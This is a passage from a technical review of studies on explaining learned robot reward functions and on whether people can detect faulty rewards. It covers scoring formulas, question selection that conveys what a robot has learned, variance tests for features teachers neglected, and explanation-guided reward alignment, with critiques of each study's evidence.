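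They also propose four tests of what a person has learned from an explanation. Two measure understanding. In one, the person describes in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and in the other, they pick the relevant features from a list and weigh them. The other two tests are closer to prediction. In one, the person chooses the trajectory that scores highest under the robot's reward, and in the other, they demonstrate the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

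A researcher scores the tests of understanding by listing the features the person named and the comparisons they made between weights, then listing the features and weight comparisons in the robot's reward. The score is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Suppose the reward depends on the distance to a laptop and, with a smaller weight, on the tilt of a cup. Its list has three items: the two features and the comparison between their weights. Someone who names both features but thinks the tilt matters more matches two of the four distinct items and scores 0.5.

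The score for a demonstration is 1 minus the fraction of the best possible return that it misses:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

Here $\xi^H$ is the person's demonstration and $\xi^*$ is the best trajectory. If their returns are 15 and 20, the score is 0.75. The formula works only for positive returns. With a reward like Reacher's, which is never above 0, a demonstration that earns −10 would score 2 if the best trajectory earns −5.

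All four tests score the person's answers by how well they match the robot's reward, even when that reward is wrong. Someone who had fully learned the feeding robot's mistaken reward would get full marks for pushing the spoon past the mouth. A high score shows that the explanation taught the person what the reward is, but they might still not object to it.

The 2021 paper only describes a planned experiment. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments comparing a broad range of explanations. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Showing them the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, although showing all or nearly all of it was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions were the next most effective, and for complex rewards they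 were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

The results don't support Sanneman and Shah's expectation that people would learn complex rewards better from behaviour than from features, at least when complexity means the number of features.

Understanding a reward also seems partly separate from predicting behaviour. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four measures of how well a person's reward matches a robot's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together, found two components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about the resulting behaviour. Further experiments gave people other tasks to do while they received the explanation. Together, the experiments suggest a trade-off between telling people everything about a reward and keeping their workload manageable. Abstractions were a promising compromise,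 but only if they suited the task and the user.

In the experiment by Anderson et al., saliency maps and reward bars improved understanding only when people saw both. According to Sanneman and Shah, participants watched an agent play a simple real-time strategy game, predicted its actions and described how it made decisions. Like the tests Sanneman and Shah propose, these tasks measure how well people understand the agent. Participants didn't have to judge whether its reward was the right one.

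### Detecting what a robot hasn't learned

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to directly testing whether people detect a wrong reward. The robot learns a linear reward by showing a person two trajectories at a time and asking which is better. Its choice of trajectories serves as the explanation. If both trajectories stack the dishes correctly but carry them at different heights, a person may infer that the robot has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them.

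A robot that asks only the most informative questions can mislead people about what it has learned. It might ask a person to compare a low trajectory that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The answer would reveal which height the person prefers, but the person might conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

To avoid this, Habibian and colleagues model what people infer from a question. Let $z$ list the average and the standard deviation of each feature in the behaviour that the robot's current estimate of the reward would produce. Let $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ be the averages and standard deviations across the trajectories in question $Q$. The model assumes that people expect the two to match:

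$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\lVert(\mu_Q,\,\sigma_Q) - z\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the robot has learned to stack with an error of 0 and has narrowed the height down to 0.5, give or take 0.3. A question with two perfect stacks at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 matches this exactly, so the exponential is 1. If the trajectory at 0.8 missed the stack by 1, the average error and its standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the exponential would fall to $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. The robot gives each question one score for how well it conveys what the robot has learned and another for how much the robot expects to learn from the answer, then chooses questions by the sum of the two.

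In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to convey what the robot had learned. They correctly identified which of three preferences it was still unsure about. In a follow-up laboratory study with ten people, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to put it at the front or back. The robot was deliberately set up so that it never learned which cup to pick up, whatever people answered.

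After twelve questions, participants rated how well the robot had learned each preference. When the robot had asked only the most informative questions, the ratings were near the middle of the scale for all three preferences, so participants hadn't noticed the fault and also doubted what the robot had learned. With questions chosen for both purposes, the same people recognised that the robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The difference in ratings was significant for all three preferences.

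The same ten people also taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to use. The robot usually needed two to four questions to learn the task. With questions chosen for both purposes, people stopped after about six, but with the most informative questions they answered all twelve without deciding that the robot was ready. Stopping earlier saved them effort, but it provides little evidence about whether they would reject a bad robot, because the researchers didn't include one that failed to learn. Questions that only made the robot look competent might have produced the same result.

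The cup experiment is better evidence, since people had to distinguish what the robot had learned from what it hadn't. But the fault was a gap in the robot's learning that its own estimate represented as uncertainty, and the questions were designed to show uncertainty. A reward network that has picked up a spurious cue may show no uncertainty, since even several networks trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. The questions could still expose a confident mistake, for example if both trajectories put the cup on the wrong shelf, but the study didn't test this.

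### Finding out what people forgot to teach

Some faults begin with the teacher. Someone who guides a robot arm by hand while it carries coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, try to find such omissions from the demonstrations themselves. They reason that a feature will vary little from one demonstration to the next if the teacher controls it carefully. For feature $i$, with value $\phi_i(\tau_j)$ in demonstration $j$ and an average of $\bar\phi_i$, the variance is

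$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i(\tau_j) - \bar\phi_i\big)^2$$

Distances to the laptop of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 in three demonstrations have a variance of 0.0004, while distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.16. How much variation is normal depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate teachers who control or ignore each one. They then find the set of ignored features that best explains the variances in the real demonstrations.

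A high variance could also mean that the teacher doesn't care about the feature. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations which explanation is right, so it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When the robot relearns the reward, it treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named feature and the old ones as evidence about the rest.

To test whether naming the feature helps, Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a real Franka arm to carry a mug. They told everyone the four goals: keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. The initial demonstrations had neglected either the laptop or the person. Each participant then gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current best trajectory, and after an explanation that named the neglected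 feature.

The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. A change of 0.01 is 1 percent of the difference in true reward between the best and worst test trajectories.

| | No guidance | Watching the robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in true reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
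| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and its advantage over the other two conditions was significant. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

The advantage is not clear-cut, because the researchers used the special weighting of old and new demonstrations only in the explanation condition. Without the weighting, its change was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable, but the study still doesn't show that the explanation made the demonstrations themselves more useful.

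The study's most relevant result for detection is that participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the neglected feature in their teaching after an explanation, but often picked the wrong feature after watching the robot. They made this mistake even though they knew all four goals and the researchers had told them to look for what the robot didn't understand. They saw only one trajectory per task, so seeing more might have helped. Still, this is evidence that people can watch a robot with a faulty reward and misdiagnose the fault.

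Naming a feature also left room for misunderstanding. When the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved the mug as far from it as they could, while others went closer than they otherwise would have, to show a safe working distance, so the two groups taught the robot opposite lessons. Participants learned from the explanation which feature the robot was uncertain about, but not what it had been doing wrong, which its own trajectory could have shown. An obvious next step would be to combine the explanation with the trajectory, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

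### Explaining a question before asking it

Asking for more demonstrations requires more work from someone who has already struggled to give good ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), the robot instead asks the person to compare two trajectories. It keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, but discards its estimates for the neglected ones. The most informative questions are then those in which the trajectories differ on a neglected feature. Before each set of questions, the robot gives an explanation that names this feature and asks the person to focus on it.

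They tested the new starting estimate and the explanation separately and together, again with 12 people and the coffee task, but this time in simulation. After ten questions, each had significantly improved the learned reward on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found questions with explanations easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. However, they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having explanations.

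The method asks people to focus on one feature and assumes that they do, so it removes all the others from the Bradley-Terry formula. This is risky if people still consider the other features. Suppose trajectory A stays further from the person than trajectory B, which adds 0.3 to its reward, but tilts the mug more, which subtracts 0.4. Someone who is asked to focus on distance but considers both features will choose B slightly more often than A. The method would treat a choice of B as evidence that the robot should move closer to the person. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features.

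Explained questions can eventually make the reward worse even when people follow the instruction perfectly. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved at first but got worse as the answers accumulated. The answers showed that the neglected feature mattered but not how much it mattered compared with the others, so the method eventually gave it too much weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the gap closes, though they haven't tested when to do this.

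Comparisons were much less tiring than guiding the arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8, against 31.7 for the people who gave explained demonstrations in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference wasn't significant.

Neither study with participants tested whether the robot could find the neglected feature by itself. The researchers had chosen the feature, and the explanation always named it correctly. Outside an experiment, the robot has to identify the feature from the variances, and it can be wrong. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sometimes flagged a feature that the teacher had demonstrated well. It then discarded a good estimate and did worse until new answers had replaced that estimate.

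### Letting people reject an explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), make detecting a wrong reward part of training. They first learn a reward from ranked trajectories. A tester who knows what the reward should be then picks a state from the training data, and the program shows the reward there and how much each feature contributes to it. If the tester rejects this explanation, the program shows one from another reward that also fits the data, and the tester chooses the better of the two.

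In their example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs. The recordings contain no dogs on their own, so they can't show whether the car should stop for one. If the first explanation gives people a weight of 1 and dogs 0, and the second gives both 1, the tester prefers the second. The program then rules out every reward whose explanation is closer to the rejected one than to the preferred one. It keeps a reward that gives dogs a weight of 0.8 but rules out one that gives them 0.3.

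With this approach, the tester can catch the mistake without thinking of a lone dog, because the low weight on dogs already shows up in an ordinary scene. Mahmud and colleagues report that the approach was effective in five domains. But it assigns a probability of zero to any reward that conflicts with even one of the tester's choices, so a single mistake by the tester may permanently rule out the correct reward.

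The method assumes that a tester can recognise a wrong explanation, which is what experiments on detection would need to establish. Even a perfect tester would miss some faults. The feeding robot's faulty reward looked correct in the area in front of the face, where nearly all the training data came from, so a tester who saw only those states would have no reason to reject the explanation. A saliency map, one of the kinds of explanation that Mahmud and colleagues use, shows only the size of each gradient, so a tester who saw only the map couldn't tell a reward for approaching the laptop from a penalty for doing so.

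### What carries over to deep reward networks

The experiments by Habibian and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues used linear rewards with a handful of features that people could name, so a list of weights described each reward completely. A deep network has no such list, and even a correct list of the features it uses may not reveal a fault. Someone who learned that the feeding reward depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth would probably approve of it. The mistake was in how the reward changed once the spoon had passed the mouth, which no single weight can express.

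The finding that people do well when they see the reward directly therefore applies best to rewards they can read, such as a small reward tree on which the agent trains. The nearest equivalents for a network are plots, saliency maps and simplified copies, each of which leaves out some information about the reward. The finding that abstractions help people is encouraging for rewards built from named concepts, provided the network detects those concepts correctly.

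The variance test needs only demonstrations and a list of features, so researchers could use it before training a deep network. But it would probably miss many spurious cues, because consistent cues are the ones that mislead a network. If every successful recording in a factory shows a lit green lamp, the lamp doesn't vary at all. In the feeding demonstrations, too, the spoon nearly always came from the front. Merker and colleagues say that a teacher may be unable to show how to handle a feature that never changes during training, yet in their test they treat low variance as a sign of good teaching.

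The experiments' findings about people probably depend less on the type of reward. There is little reason to think that people who misdiagnosed a four-feature reward after watching the robot would do better with a network. Workload should also rise as an explanation gets longer, whatever kind of model it describes. But the samples are small. The studies with real robots had 10 or 12 participants each, so they could easily have missed moderate differences in workload or preference.

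The effect of wrong explanations is the most uncertain. Saliency maps can be misleading, but the participants who taught the Franka arm received only correct explanations. Once the robot had named a feature, they were less consistent about the others. For instance, when it named the distance to the person, the distances from the laptop in their demonstrations were 3.4 times as spread out as with no guidance. If the robot had named the wrong feature, participants might have neglected the one that needed attention and left believing they had fixed the problem.

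A direct test of detection would have to include sound rewards as well as faulty ones. If an explanation led people to reject 80 percent of the faulty rewards but also 70 percent of the sound ones, it would mostly have made them suspicious of rewards in general. The Feeding reward from Tien and colleagues' study would be a good faulty example, because its fault arose in training rather than by an experimenter's design. Researchers could show some participants this reward and others a sound one, using plots, saliency maps or recordings of the robot. They could then ask all the participants whether they would let the robot feed someone.
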